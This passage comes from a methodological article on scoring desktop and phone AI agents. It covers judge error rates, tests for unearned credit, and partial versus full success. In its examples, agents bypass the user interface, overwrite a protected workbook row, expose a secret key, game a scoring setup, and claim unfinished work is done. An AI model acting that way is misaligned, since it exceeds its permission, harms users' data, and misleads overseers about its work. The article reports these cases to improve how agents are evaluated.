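If the two error rates are known, their effect on a completion rate is simple to calculate:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

The first part is the credit for items the agent met and the judge recognised as met. The second is the credit for items the agent did not meet. The table applies the formula to a strict judge and a lenient one. The strict judge has the Universal Verifier's error rates for outcomes on the internal set, applied here to items as an illustration. The lenient judge has the item error rates from Jang and colleagues.

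| True completion rate | Strict judge (misses 32%, wrongly credits 1%) | Lenient judge (misses 4%, wrongly credits 19%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.1% | 42.1% |
| 60% | 41.2% | 65.2% |
| 90% | 61.3% | 88.3% |

An agent that truly completes 30% of the items scores slightly higher with the lenient judge than an agent that truly completes 60% scores with the strict one. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, even on the same tasks and items.

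Both judges also shrink the differences between agents. The observed gap between two agents equals the true gap multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the judge's two error rates, which is 0.67 for the strict judge and 0.77 for the lenient one. A true gap of 30 points appears as about 20 points with the strict judge and 23 with the lenient one. The agents' ranking stays the same as long as a judge's error rates are the same for every agent.

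That condition may not hold. Suppose two agents both complete 60% of the items, and the lenient judge credits 19% of the first agent's unmet items but 30% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more convincing reports. They would score 65.2% and 69.6%. More runs would not remove this difference, because it comes from the judge and not from chance.

If the error rates are known and stable, an evaluator can reverse the calculation:

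true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate)

For an observed score of 65.2% with the lenient judge, the corrected score is (0.652 − 0.19) / 0.77 = 0.60. The correction is only as accurate as the estimated error rates, so reports should show the uncorrected score beside the corrected one.

As with coded checks, small error rates add up in an all-items test. If an agent completes all ten items of a task and the judge has an independent 5% chance of marking each one incomplete, about 40% of these runs will fail (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Their average completion rate falls only to 95%.

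A judge's false positives are less likely to make a run pass an all-items test when the run has several unmet items, because the judge has to wrongly mark every one of them as met. If the false-positive rate is 19% and errors are independent, a run with one unmet item passes at most 19% of the time, and a run with two passes at most about 4% of the time.

Judge errors can cluster too. The judge used by Jang and colleagues missed 4% of completed items. With six items per task, independent errors would cause it to reject about 22% of perfect runs, but it rejected only 3%. Most of the missed items were evidently either in runs that failed another item anyway or concentrated in a few runs. Measuring the error rate of the all-items verdict directly is therefore better than calculating it from the error rate per item.

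### Validating a judge on a labelled sample

Before validating the judge, the evaluator should finalize the checklist, the judge model and the prompt. If the evaluator used labelled runs to improve the prompt, the validation should use new labelled runs, because a judge will usually do better on the runs it was tuned on.

The sample should include runs from every agent in the comparison, especially any agent built on the same model as the judge. It should also include enough unmet items, since only those can produce false positives. If the judge wrongly credits 10 of 100 unmet items, the estimated false-positive rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 16%. The interval is wider if the unmet items come from only a few runs.

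One way to get enough of both kinds is to sample by the judge's verdict. In a validation described in *CUA-Universe* (2026), annotators labelled 30 accepted and 30 rejected runs for each of 16 applications, without knowing the judge's score. Of the 480 accepted runs, 475 were fully successful and the other five were partly successful. Of the 480 rejected runs, 25 (5.2%) were fully successful.

That 5.2% is the share of rejections that were wrong. The false-negative rate in the formula is the share of successful runs that the judge rejected, and it depends on how many runs the judge rejects overall. These results imply a false-negative rate of about 7% if the judge accepts 40% of all runs, but 32% if it accepts only 10%. The evaluator therefore has to weight the two halves of the sample by the actual acceptance rate, as *CUA-Universe* does before calculating its kappa of 0.94.

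At least two people should label each item independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or the agent's name. They should have the final files and messages as well as the screenshots, and be able to answer "cannot tell". In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four annotators labelled each of 931 runs and settled disagreements by discussion. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of the labels before discussion. The original labels are worth keeping so that the judge's agreement with people can be compared with how well people agree with each other on the same items.

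The evaluator can then calculate both error rates, for all items together and for each agent and type of item. The rates can differ even when the numbers of errors in each direction are equal. In *iOSWorld*, the judge wrongly credited 79 items and wrongly failed 69 across 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, so the errors almost cancel out in the average score. But people gave the runs an average score of 0.70, which means far fewer items were unmet than met, so the false-positive rate was probably two to three times the false-negative rate. With a weaker agent, which leaves more items unmet, the same judge would inflate the score.

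If one type of item has a high error rate, the evaluator can reword it, give the judge better evidence or replace the judge with code. After any change, the evaluator should check the scoring again on runs that weren't used to find the problem. A new judge model also needs to be validated, even if it is generally more capable. When Rosset and colleagues kept the checklists fixed and replaced GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 as the scoring model, the false-positive rate on the outcome fell from 12% to zero, but the false-negative rate rose from 14% to 28%.

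## Testing a checklist for unearned and missing credit

A checklist can produce a misleading score even when a program or judge applies every item correctly, because the items may credit work the agent did not do or leave out something the user asked for. The evaluator can check for both faults by scoring a few runs whose correct result is already clear.

| Test run | What an unexpected score reveals |
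|---|---|
| An idle agent, which stops as soon as it starts | Items that pass without any work |
| A correct solution by a person | Impossible items, wrong expected values and broken checks |
| A correct solution by another route | Items that depend on the method |
| A near miss, which is correct apart from one planted error | Items that are too loose, and requirements that have no item |
| Runs by real agents, read in full | Shortcuts and solutions that the author did not foresee |

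Reviewing only failed runs can reveal missing credit but not unearned credit. Dong and colleagues, for example, sampled only runs that benchmarks had recorded as failures, so their audit can't show how often agents get credit they didn't earn.

### Credit for doing nothing

An idle agent scores 1/8, or 12.5%, on the invoice task because it leaves the older rows unchanged. Testing with an idle agent can also reveal mistakes in the starting state. If the setup script had left February's report in the Reports folder, the agent would also pass item 5, which accepts a PDF with any name, and score 25%. The author could fix this by requiring a PDF that did not exist before the run.

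MacAgentBench also gives unearned credit. Two InternVL3.5 models can't produce the output format that the OpenClaw framework needs to carry out actions, so their runs end after one step. They complete no tasks, yet both score 4.9% on the multi-application checklists. Fu and colleagues explain that some items check that the agent has not caused damage, for example by changing files it should have left alone.

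A few unearned points matter little to a strong agent, but they can be most of a weak agent's score. The weakest pairing that could act scored 5.4%, half a point above the unusable ones. The effect is larger in some categories. On items about file operations, the unusable pairings score 16.3%, and so does the smaller InternVL3.5 model with Agent-S3, a framework it can use. An agent can get that 16.3% by doing nothing, but a reader might mistake it for some skill with files.

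Pass/fail scoring can have this problem too. In τ-bench, agents handle customer-service requests, and the evaluator checks the database and, in some tasks, the text of the reply. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returns immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) later found that an empty run passes 5 of 115 retail tasks. In one τ-bench task, a customer asks for a refund, and the agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable. An agent that does nothing passes because a correct refusal also leaves the database unchanged. Checking that the agent explained the refusal would fix such tasks.

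An agent that acts without understanding the task is a harder test of a checklist than an idle one. *CogArena* (2026), which tests agents on interactive behavioural experiments, uses a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. After the first round of runs, its developers tightened two checks, replaced one and dropped one because random answers passed them too easily.

Random clicks would rarely achieve anything on a desktop, so a better test is an agent that does only the easy parts. In the invoice task, such an agent could export the workbook as a PDF without adding the invoices and email it to Dana. It would pass items 4, 5 and 7 and score 37.5%, even though Dana would receive an outdated sheet.

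### Three ways to remove the idle credit

The evaluator can subtract the idle score and rescale the rest:

adjusted score = (score − idle score) / (1 − idle score)

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) uses this kind of adjustment for prediction tasks. It fills in missing answers with uninformative ones, such as an empty string or a confidence of 0.5. An agent that gives only such answers scores 0, and one that matches every correct answer scores 1. Applying the formula to MacAgentBench's overall averages would lower the weakest working pairing's score from 5.4% to about 0.5%, but the best pairing's score only from 75.0% to 73.7%.

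The second option is to count preservation items only after the agent has passed at least one other item. The third is to take them out of the fraction and treat damage as a veto that sets the score to zero. The table shows each method's scores for four runs of the invoice task.

| Run | Plain fraction | Idle score subtracted | Preservation counted after progress | Damage as a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
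| Does nothing | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistypes one new amount, as in the earlier example | 62.5% | 57.1% | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Does everything asked but overwrites an older row | 87.5% | 85.7% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Overwrites an older row and does nothing else | 0% | −14.3% | 0% | 0% |

Subtraction is the only one of the three that distinguishes an idle agent from one that only did damage. However, it can produce a negative score, which is hard to explain as a completion rate. The formula also fails if an idle agent passes every item, because the denominator is then zero, but such a task needs repair anyway.

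If preservation counts only after the agent has made progress, most runs keep their ordinary fraction, but the first useful item adds two points out of eight instead of one. The rule also depends on what counts as progress. An agent that exports an unchanged workbook passes item 5, so it gets the preservation credit too.

A veto, as in RealMobile, suits damage that would make the rest of the work worthless to the user. But it penalizes one changed cell as heavily as a deleted workbook, and a single error in the damage check can reduce a perfect run's score to zero.

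Most benchmarks probably need only keep the plain fraction, publish the idle score beside it so readers can subtract it, and report damage separately. Vetoes are best kept for a short list of serious errors, with a person checking each one.

### Correct solutions and planted errors

A correct human solution should pass all eight items. The person performing it should work from the instruction without reading the checklist, because someone who has read the items will tend to do what they require. If an item fails, the fault may be in the check, the instruction or the environment.

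A second correct solution should differ from the first wherever the instruction allows. In the invoice task, the tester could put the new rows at the top of the table and make the PDF with a printer driver that saves each page as an image. The check for item 4 will wrongly fail this solution if it looks for the older rows in their original positions, so it should match rows by invoice number. Item 6 will also fail if the program reads only the PDF's text layer, so the author could add text recognition or give that item to a judge. This test is worth running because rejecting correct alternatives was one cause of the false negatives in OSWorld-Verified.

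Near misses test whether a scorer gives credit for work that looks right but is wrong. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes a simple version for τ-bench that needs no new model calls. The test replays a passing run with the content of one database write changed but its format kept. The score falls from 1.0 to 0.0, and putting a wrong answer in the required text has the same effect. The scorer therefore responds to the content of the work as well as its form.

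With a checklist, the tester can also predict which items should fail.

| Planted error in an otherwise correct run | Items that should fail |
|---|---|
| The third amount is 69.25 in the workbook and PDF, and the total is wrong to match | 3, 6 and 8 |
| An older amount changes after the agent exports the PDF | 4 |
| The agent exports the PDF before adding the new rows | 6 |
| The email to Dana stays in Drafts | 7 and 8 |
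| The PDF contains only the three new rows | 6 |

The last error reveals a gap in the invoice checklist. Item 6 requires the PDF to show the three correct rows, so a PDF with only those rows passes, and the run scores 100%. But the user asked for the sheet, which now has fifteen rows. The check for item 6 should also count the rows.

Software engineers use the same idea, called mutation testing, to measure how many faults a set of tests can detect. If a tester plants 20 errors in the invoice task and 17 lower the score, the checklist misses 15% of them. That figure depends on which errors the tester chooses, so it is more useful if they resemble mistakes that agents have made.

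Checklist items scored by a model also need to be tested on near misses. *OSWORLD 2.0* tests each judge prompt on correct states and on incorrect ones that are easy to mistake for them. In a separate validation with three states from each of 20 tasks, four judge models agreed with human labels on 93.0% to 98.5% of the judged items. These figures count both wrongly given and wrongly refused credit as disagreement, so judges with the same agreement rate can differ in which error they make.

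### OSWorld 2.0's three-stage audit

OSWorld 2.0 combines several of these tests. First, a coding agent writes unit tests, small programs that check whether the scoring code gives the expected result in known cases. The two annotators then attempt the task, followed by the agents. If any of the three stages reveals a disagreement, the team revises the task or its checklist.

The stages find different faults. Unit tests can run every time the code changes, but a coding agent that works from the checklist may repeat the checklist's mistakes. People can tell whether the task makes sense, but two careful people may solve it in much the same way, and agents often take routes that people would not. GPT-5.5, for instance, works mainly through code and files, even where a person would use the menus.

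The team tests the checklist for both unearned and missing credit. To find unearned credit, it looks for ways to pass an item without doing what the user asked, such as editing browser storage or a project's metadata. Coding agents also write adversarial tests for the scoring.

The team gives the example of the walking-route check, which covers only the waypoints and so accepts a driving route. Testing the check on a correct human solution would miss this fault, because the person would choose a walking route and get full credit. A near miss that changes only the travel mode would expose it, as would a run in which an agent left the map set to driving. The check needs to read the travel mode as well as the waypoints.

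To find missing credit, the team looks for correct work that the evaluator marks down. Fixing missing credit can create unearned credit, and vice versa, since a check that accepts more formats may also accept more wrong answers. So it makes sense to rerun both the correct solutions and the near misses after every change.

The team doesn't report how many faults each stage found, so it is hard to tell which stage a smaller project could skip. MiniMax M3 scored exactly zero on about 45% of the tasks, which is some indirect evidence that many of the checklists give no credit for leaving the workspace unchanged.

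*HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of healthcare tasks, also uses agent runs to vet tasks before accepting them. Its reviewers look for unintended shortcuts, such as an evaluation script left where the agent could read it, and for tasks with more than one reasonable answer. Tasks with either problem go back for redesign.

Reading runs can also reveal simple faults that have survived other checks. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a WildClawBench task in which the agent had to summarise a book chapter. The agent read the chapter and stopped without writing anything, and the evaluator gave it full credit. If there are too many runs to read, good places to start are high scores from weak agents, zeros from strong agents, and runs where the agent's final message conflicts with the score.

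### What the items leave out

A checklist has good coverage if its items would detect most of the ways the result could disappoint the user. The number of items is a poor measure of coverage, because a long list can check the same few properties repeatedly. DuMateBench publishes the types of its 1,257 items, so readers can see what they cover.

| Type of check | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The output exists in the right place | 482 | 38.35% |
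| It has the required content | 459 | 36.52% |
| It has a valid format | 228 | 18.14% |
| The folder structure is right | 34 | 2.70% |
| A specialised program approves it | 33 | 2.62% |
| It has no forbidden content | 21 | 1.67% |

Existence and format checks make up about 56% of the items. An agent could pass all of them by putting valid files in the right places, even if the contents were useless. These checks are worth having because a missing file is a serious failure, but passing them is the easiest part of many office tasks.

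Niu and colleagues tested 20 combinations of agent and model. Eighteen scored between 0.77 and 0.91 on the checklist, and the other two scored 0.61 and 0.73. A separate model judge, which assessed the quality of the finished files, scored all 20 combinations 3 to 14 points lower. This gap alone doesn't prove that the checklist is lenient, because the judge grades each criterion from 0 to 4, while a checklist item is either met or not.

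The models' ranking is better evidence. Averaged over the five agents, GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the checklist (85.2% against 84.7%), but DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads by more than five points on the judge's score (79.5% against 74.1%). A difference in scale alone would not reverse the order. The judge may have its own biases, but it probably measures qualities that the checklist mostly leaves out.

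In one failed run, the agent had to write an investment report from supplied Word documents and keep every figure consistent with them. It wrote that a trading lot was 2,000 shares instead of the 2,500 in the source. Existence and format checks can't detect this error, and a content check can detect it only if it covers that figure.

Niu and colleagues deal with the gap by giving the checklist 30% of the final score and the judge 70%. Another approach, which keeps the score easy to check, is to add items for the most important facts. For qualities such as a clear layout or useful analysis, a separate quality score is probably better than a long list of yes/no items.

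### Side effects that no item covers

In the invoice task, an agent could delete the three emails after reading them and still pass all eight items, because the only preservation item covers the older rows.

OSWorld 2.0's separate safety report addresses part of this problem by applying eight checks to a subset of tasks. The checks cover broad kinds of harm, such as exposed credentials, damaged documents, full disks, leftover processes and weakened security settings. In one run, the agent uploaded a code project successfully but exposed a secret key in one of its files. In another, the agent noticed that only about 398 MB of disk space remained and still downloaded 372 MB of audio.

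The paper gives examples of failed checks but no failure rates, though it does count some behaviours in 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In about a third of those runs, the agent bypassed the interface a user would see, for example by changing system settings or forcing applications to close. Some of these actions may be harmless, and a final-state checklist is designed to allow unusual routes, so there is good reason to report the actions separately rather than deduct them from the completion rate.

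An evaluator can detect more unexpected changes by comparing the whole workspace before and after the run. For the invoice task, the expected changes are three new rows, one new PDF and one sent email. A reviewer checks any others. The comparison would catch the deleted emails without a dedicated checklist item, but it would also list caches, logs and other files that applications change in normal use. The evaluator can run the idle agent first to identify changes that happen anyway, then filter them out.

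### What unfinished work is worth to a user

Even if every item is fair and every check is correct, a score of 75% doesn't mean that the user received 75% of the benefit. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic picture of unfinished work than most benchmarks can. Eight blind screen-reader users tried an agent on their own computers for three weeks, giving it 1,258 commands across 12 applications.

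The agent, which ran on GPT-5, completed 52.5% of the commands and partly completed another 34.3%. On the partly completed commands, it finished an average of 68.3% of the steps that the annotators considered necessary. If the study had used those steps as a checklist, the partly completed commands would have added about 23 points to the completion rate.

Some of those runs were more useful to the user than others. When asked to change a font to Arial and its size to 14, the agent sometimes changed only the font, which left one simple correction. When asked to save a Word file as a PDF, it opened the export option and chose PDF but never pressed the final Save button, so the user got no file. In Excel, it created the sheet the user wanted but then kept creating more, which the user had to delete.

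Items based on results would match this value better than items based on steps. The unfinished export would get no credit for the PDF, and a preservation item could catch the extra sheets. But even good items don't measure the effort of finding out where the agent stopped. For example, a screen-reader user may have to search for an extra sheet that a sighted user might notice at a glance.

Participants also wanted help with part of a task. Some wanted the agent to explain an unfamiliar menu or suggest the next step and leave the rest to them. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Partial work is therefore more useful when the agent stops at a sensible point and explains what remains. In the invoice task, an agent that enters the rows and reports that it couldn't send the email has saved the user some typing. If it claims to have finished instead, it gets the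 same score, but Dana may be left waiting for the email.

Kodandaram and colleagues did not ask participants how valuable each unfinished result was, so their study doesn't show how useful a given completion rate is. The sample was also small. Some participants avoided sensitive tasks, and some stopped trying tasks like those that had failed before, which is a harmful effect of unfinished work that checklists don't record.

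Partial credit can help developers diagnose an agent's failures even when the score doesn't measure the agent's value to users. A developer who learns that an agent reliably exports PDFs but fails to send them knows what to fix, even if users get nothing from the current version. This defense of partial credit is weaker when a company uses the score to advertise a product, because buyers will reasonably read it as a measure of how much work the agent can do for them.

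### Whether agents learn to collect easy items

Using partial credit in training could also affect how agents behave. In reinforcement learning, an agent makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earn a high reward. If the reward is the plain completion rate, sending Dana an outdated PDF earns the agent 37.5% for very little work.

Completing the whole task still earns more credit, so an agent that sometimes succeeds has a reason to improve. The risk is greatest when the agent almost never completes the hard items, because it can then reliably get credit only for the easy ones. TheAgentCompany's scoring rule would halve the reward for the outdated PDF from 37.5% to 18.75%. A gate could reduce it further, to the 12.5% for preservation, by withholding credit for the PDF and email until the new rows are in the workbook.

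Agents can tailor their work to a known scoring method. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* describes an agent that had to write a strong program for CoreWars, a game in which small programs fight inside a simulated computer. The evaluation ran 100 consecutive rounds against each opponent and kept some memory between rounds. The agent recognised this and wrote a program that tried two strategies in the early rounds, then stayed with the one that won more often. This approach suited that evaluation but would not work if the memory were cleared after each round.

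In that example, an agent adapted to a scoring method during a test, which doesn't show that training on partial credit teaches agents to collect easy items. The OSWorld 2.0 team warns that strong agents can exploit vague criteria, but it designed its items to measure agents, not to train them. The concern therefore rests mainly on reasoning about the incentive. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of the same agent, one on partial credit and one on full completion, and scoring both with a second checklist that neither had seen in training. If the copy trained on partial credit gained mostly on items such as "a PDF exists" and finished no more tasks, that would be good evidence of the problem.

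## How completion rates compare with end-to-end success rates

An agent can complete more checklist items than another but finish fewer tasks. When *OSWORLD 2.0* came out in June 2026, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but finished fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). How much the two measures can differ depends first on how a benchmark defines success.

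### Three meanings of success

In MacAgentBench, Fu and colleagues count a multi-application task as a success only if every checklist item passes. OSWorld 2.0 uses the same rule for its success rate, which Epoch AI calls "binary accuracy". Under this rule the success rate can't be higher than the completion rate, because a successful run counts as 100% in both and a failed run counts as 0% in the success rate.

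WindowsWorld has no such link. Li and colleagues ask the model judge about the final state separately, so a run can succeed with an item unmet, as at least 14 of the Agent-S3 runs did. The two scores also cover different tasks. The completion rate covers the 169 feasible tasks, while the success rate also covers 12 infeasible ones, where the right response is to report that the task can't be done. (The published percentages imply these counts.)

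Including the infeasible tasks barely changes the best agent's success rate, which was 20.4% on all tasks and 20.7% on the feasible ones. UiPath's Screen Agent, however, succeeded on half of the infeasible tasks, 3% of the single-application tasks and none of the rest, so nearly all of its 4.6% success rate came from correctly giving up on infeasible tasks. Li and colleagues point out that this agent often deems tasks incomplete.

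Zhou and colleagues count a run on their phone benchmark as successful if the agent finishes within 30 steps, does not wrongly judge the task to be complete, and does not repeat the same action more than five times in a row. None of these conditions refers to the checklist. With GPT-4o, their agent had a success rate of 84.0% and a completion rate of 79.1%. The success rate could not be higher than the completion rate if success required completing every checklist item.

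The test set has 25 tasks, so 21 runs succeeded. Those runs completed at most 94% of their items on average, a figure that assumes the other four runs completed nothing. An older agent, Mobile-Agent-E, is a clearer case. On the simpler tasks it had a success rate of 80.0% and a completion rate of 63.4%, so its successful runs completed at most 79% of their items on average.

The likely reason is that so many checklist items describe steps. An agent that writes a good note about three electric cars without comparing their specifications has arguably finished the task, but it fails the item for the comparison.

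OSWorld-Pro has a similar gap. Dong reports 75.7% for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld-Pro's sequence of sub-goals, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld, which checks only the end state. An agent can reach the right end state while skipping a sub-goal. The two figures may not cover exactly the same tasks, so the gap is only approximate.

### From items to finished tasks

The formulas below apply only when success means that every item is met. Suppose a task has n equal items and the agent meets each one with probability p, independently of the others. Then

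completion rate = p

success rate = pⁿ

With p = 0.9 and 27 items, the success rate is about 6%.

In a chain, each item is possible only after the one before it, and the run stops at the first failure. The agent then completes item k with probability pᵏ, so the completion rate is the average of these probabilities:

completion rate = (p + p² + … + pⁿ) / n

success rate = pⁿ

If a task has five checklist items that must be completed in order, and an agent has an 80% chance of completing each item once it has completed the earlier ones, its probabilities of completing the five items are 80%, 64%, 51%, 41% and 33%. The expected completion rate is the average of these, 54%, while the success rate is the probability of completing the last item, 33%.

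| Five-item task | Chance of meeting each item it attempts | Completion rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent items | 80% | 80% | 33% |
| Chain | 80% | 54% | 33% |
| Independent items | 54% | 54% | 4.5% |

Two agents can therefore have the same success rate and very different completion rates, or the same completion rate and very different success rates. In the chain, the missed items are concentrated in the runs that stopped early, so more runs complete every item than when misses are spread evenly and almost every run has one.

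The completion rate does set limits on the success rate, whatever the pattern of failures. Call the completion rate c and the success rate s. A failed run scores at least zero, so s can't exceed c. A failed run also misses at least one item, so the average shortfall, 1 − c, must be at least (1 − s)/n. Rearranging gives

max(0, 1 − n(1 − c)) ≤ s ≤ c

On the eight-item invoice task, an agent with a completion rate of 90% could have a success rate anywhere from 20% to 90%. With 27 items, the range is 0% to 90%, and the lower limit rises above zero only when the completion rate passes 96.3%. If tasks differ in length, using the number of items in the longest checklist as n keeps the lower limit valid. If items have different weights, the lightest item's share of the total weight replaces 1/n.

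Agents complete far more whole tasks than they would if success on each checklist item were independent of the others. GPT-5.4 completed 64.1% of the items on MacAgentBench's multi-application tasks, which have about four items each. If the items were independent, its success rate would be about 16%, but it was 48.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% on OSWorld 2.0. With 27 independent items per task, it would have finished fewer than one task in ten million, but it finished about a fifth.

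Failures evidently cluster in some tasks, while in others the agent meets every item. Opus 4.8's completion and success rates are what one would expect if each task had between two and three independent items, rather than 27. Readers therefore can't calculate a success rate from a completion rate and the number of items, so a benchmark has to publish both rates.

### How far the failed runs got

With both figures, a reader can calculate how much of the checklist the agent completed when it failed. Successful runs score 100%, so the completion rate is c = s + (1 − s) × f, where f is the average completion of the failed runs. Therefore

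f = (c − s) / (1 − s)

The table applies this to published results. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark and date | Agent | Completion rate | Success rate | Average completion of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8 | 20.6 | 43.1 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 49.5 | 13.0 | 42.0 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard, early December 2026 | Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | 77.7 | 44.3 | 59.9 |
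| | Muse Spark 1.3 | 69.6 | 39.3 | 49.9 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7 | 27.3 | 48.7 |
| MacAgentBench, multi-application tasks, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw | 75.0 | 63.6 | 31.3 |
| | GPT-5.4 with screenshots | 64.1 | 48.6 | 30.2 |
| WindowsWorld, April 2026 | Gemini-3-flash | 50.3 | 20.4 | Does not apply |

Values in the last column can't be compared between benchmarks, because a failed run on a four-item task can score at most 75%, while one on a 27-item task can score up to 96%. The formula doesn't apply to WindowsWorld, where a successful run may have unmet items.

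Completion rates can distinguish agents with similar success rates on the same benchmark. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OpenComputer* lists May 2026 results for OpenComputer, a benchmark of 1,000 desktop tasks with programmatic checks. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have similar success rates, 68.3% and 64.4%, but average rewards of 88.4% and 76.6%. If the reward is the share of checks passed and success requires passing all of them, GPT-5.4's failed runs passed an average of 63% of their checks and Sonnet's only 34%. GPT-5.4's failures would then mostly involve missing the last details, while Sonnet would more often miss large parts of a task.

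### Reading the current leaderboards

Between June and early December, the top published success rate on OSWorld 2.0 more than doubled, from 20.6% to 44.3%, and the top partial score rose from 54.8% to 77.7%. The share of credit earned by failed runs also rose, from about 43% to about 60%.

The *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard, which Snorkel AI hosts, lists Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort twice, with no explanation. One row has a partial score of 77.7% and a success rate of 44.3%, and the other has 68.3% and 31.4%. Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks, attributes the lower pair to Snorkel's own run. The higher success rate doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 108, so that row may cover a subset of the tasks or average several runs.

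Steel.dev also warns that scores on the benchmark's offline subset can't be compared directly with scores on the full set. Gemini 4 Argon's partial score of 69.2% comes from that subset, and Google chose it as the best of three runs.

Changing the test setup can move the two measures by different amounts. Using its own control software, Meta reported a partial score of 66.9% and a success rate of 32.0% for Muse Spark 1.3. The Snorkel leaderboard lists 69.6% and 39.3% for the same model, which is 2.7 points higher on partial score and 7.3 points higher on success. Correcting a few details can turn several nearly complete tasks into successes while adding little to the average partial score.

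Websites also differ in which figure they put first. Epoch AI charts the success rate. Steel.dev's *OSWORLD 2.0* page ranks by partial score because full completion is so rare. AnotherWrapper, a site that collects model scores, listed Claude Fable 5.1 first in September on its page *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026), with 41.7% under the all-items rule. Anthropic lists a partial score of 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on a later version of the benchmark, but most of the difference between these two scores could come from the change of measure rather than from improvement in the model.

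This confusion has already appeared in the news. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, reported a "73% success rate" for Simular's agent Sai and took it to mean that agents could handle roughly three quarters of the tasks without human help. Sai's 73% is almost certainly a partial score, because the article compares it with 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is close to that model's partial score and more than twice its success rate. Claude Opus 5 had a partial score of 73.1% at its second-highest effort setting but finished only a third of the tasks.

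### When the two measures rank agents differently

The reversal between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 is one of several. Each cell below gives the completion rate and then the success rate, in percent.

| Benchmark | Ahead on completion | Ahead on success |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, June 2026 | GPT-5.5: 49.5 / 13.0 | Claude Opus 4.7: 48.9 / 18.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard | Claude Opus 5, extra-high effort: 73.1 / 33.3 | Claude Opus 5, high effort: 68.9 / 36.9 |
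| OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard | Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum effort: 41.5 / 8.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium effort: 33.9 / 9.3 |
| MacAgentBench | GPT-5.4 with Agent-S3: 59.3 / 41.4 | GPT-5.4 with OpenClaw: 56.3 / 45.0 |
| MacAgentBench | OpenCUA-7B: 13.6 / 1.4 | Qwen3VL-8B: 9.0 / 2.1 |
| OpenComputer | EvoCUA-8B: 38.1 / 10.9 | Gemini-3-Flash: 37.0 / 16.4 |

Some of these reversals depend on a difference of one finished task, which could easily be chance. OpenCUA-7B finished two of 140 tasks and Qwen3VL-8B finished three, and the two Sonnet settings also differ by one. Sonnet's lead of almost eight points on partial score at maximum effort is harder to dismiss.

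The GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 result has a better explanation, because *OSWORLD 2.0* reports how often each model scored exactly zero. Opus scored zero on 31% of the tasks, compared with 19% for GPT-5.5. The Opus figure comes from a run in which it made one tool call at a time and had a partial score of 49.1% and a success rate of 13.9%. GPT-5.5 therefore made progress on more tasks, but Opus got further on the tasks it only partly completed, averaging about 64% of the credit compared with about 54% for GPT-5.5.

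Opus therefore stood to gain more from a small improvement. When it could make several tool calls at once, its success rate rose from 13.9% to 18.2%, while its partial score stayed at about 49%.

A purchase-order task illustrates the two styles of failure. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's XML directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed an approval recorded in another system. Both runs failed, but a developer would need to fix a different problem in each.

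Longer runs also affect the two measures differently. The leaderboard has results for Opus 4.7 with three limits on the number of steps.

| Step limit | Partial score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 20.3% | 4.6% |
| 300 | 39.8% | 13.0% |
| 500 | 49.1% | 13.9% |

Going from 300 to 500 steps added more than nine points of partial credit but only one completed task. This fits OSWorld 2.0's conclusion that extra inference raises partial credit but not completion. The comparison between models fits less well, because Opus 4.8 used about six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5 and led by more on success (7.6 points) than on partial score (5.3 points). However, the extra tokens may not be the reason for either gap, since the models themselves differ.

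### Are multi-application tasks harder, or just longer?

Multi-application tasks usually need more actions, which could explain their low scores. To separate the effect of action count from that of using several applications, Li and colleagues picked single-application and simple multi-application tasks from WindowsWorld that need about the same number of actions (on average, at least 10.9 and 11.3, respectively).

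| | Single-application tasks | Multi-application tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 65.7% | 35.1% |
| Success rate | 46.2% | 14.3% |

Although the tasks were about equally long, the success rate fell by more than two thirds and the completion rate by a little under half. A longer checklist can't directly cause the larger fall in success rate, because WindowsWorld checks the final state separately. Li and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is switching between applications and keeping track of their state, rather than the number of steps.

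The comparison is small, since WindowsWorld has only about 40 single-application tasks. Multi-application tasks may also differ in other ways, such as needing an email account or more complicated files. But the gap is large enough to suggest that carrying information between programs is an obstacle.

### Correct parts, unfinished whole

*INTERLOCK* (Hao, He and colleagues, 2026) examines why an agent that gets most items right can still fail the task. Interlock is a system for generating practice tasks for agents. In the paper's opening example, an agent books the right flight but leaves the work incomplete because it doesn't update the schedule or the budget.

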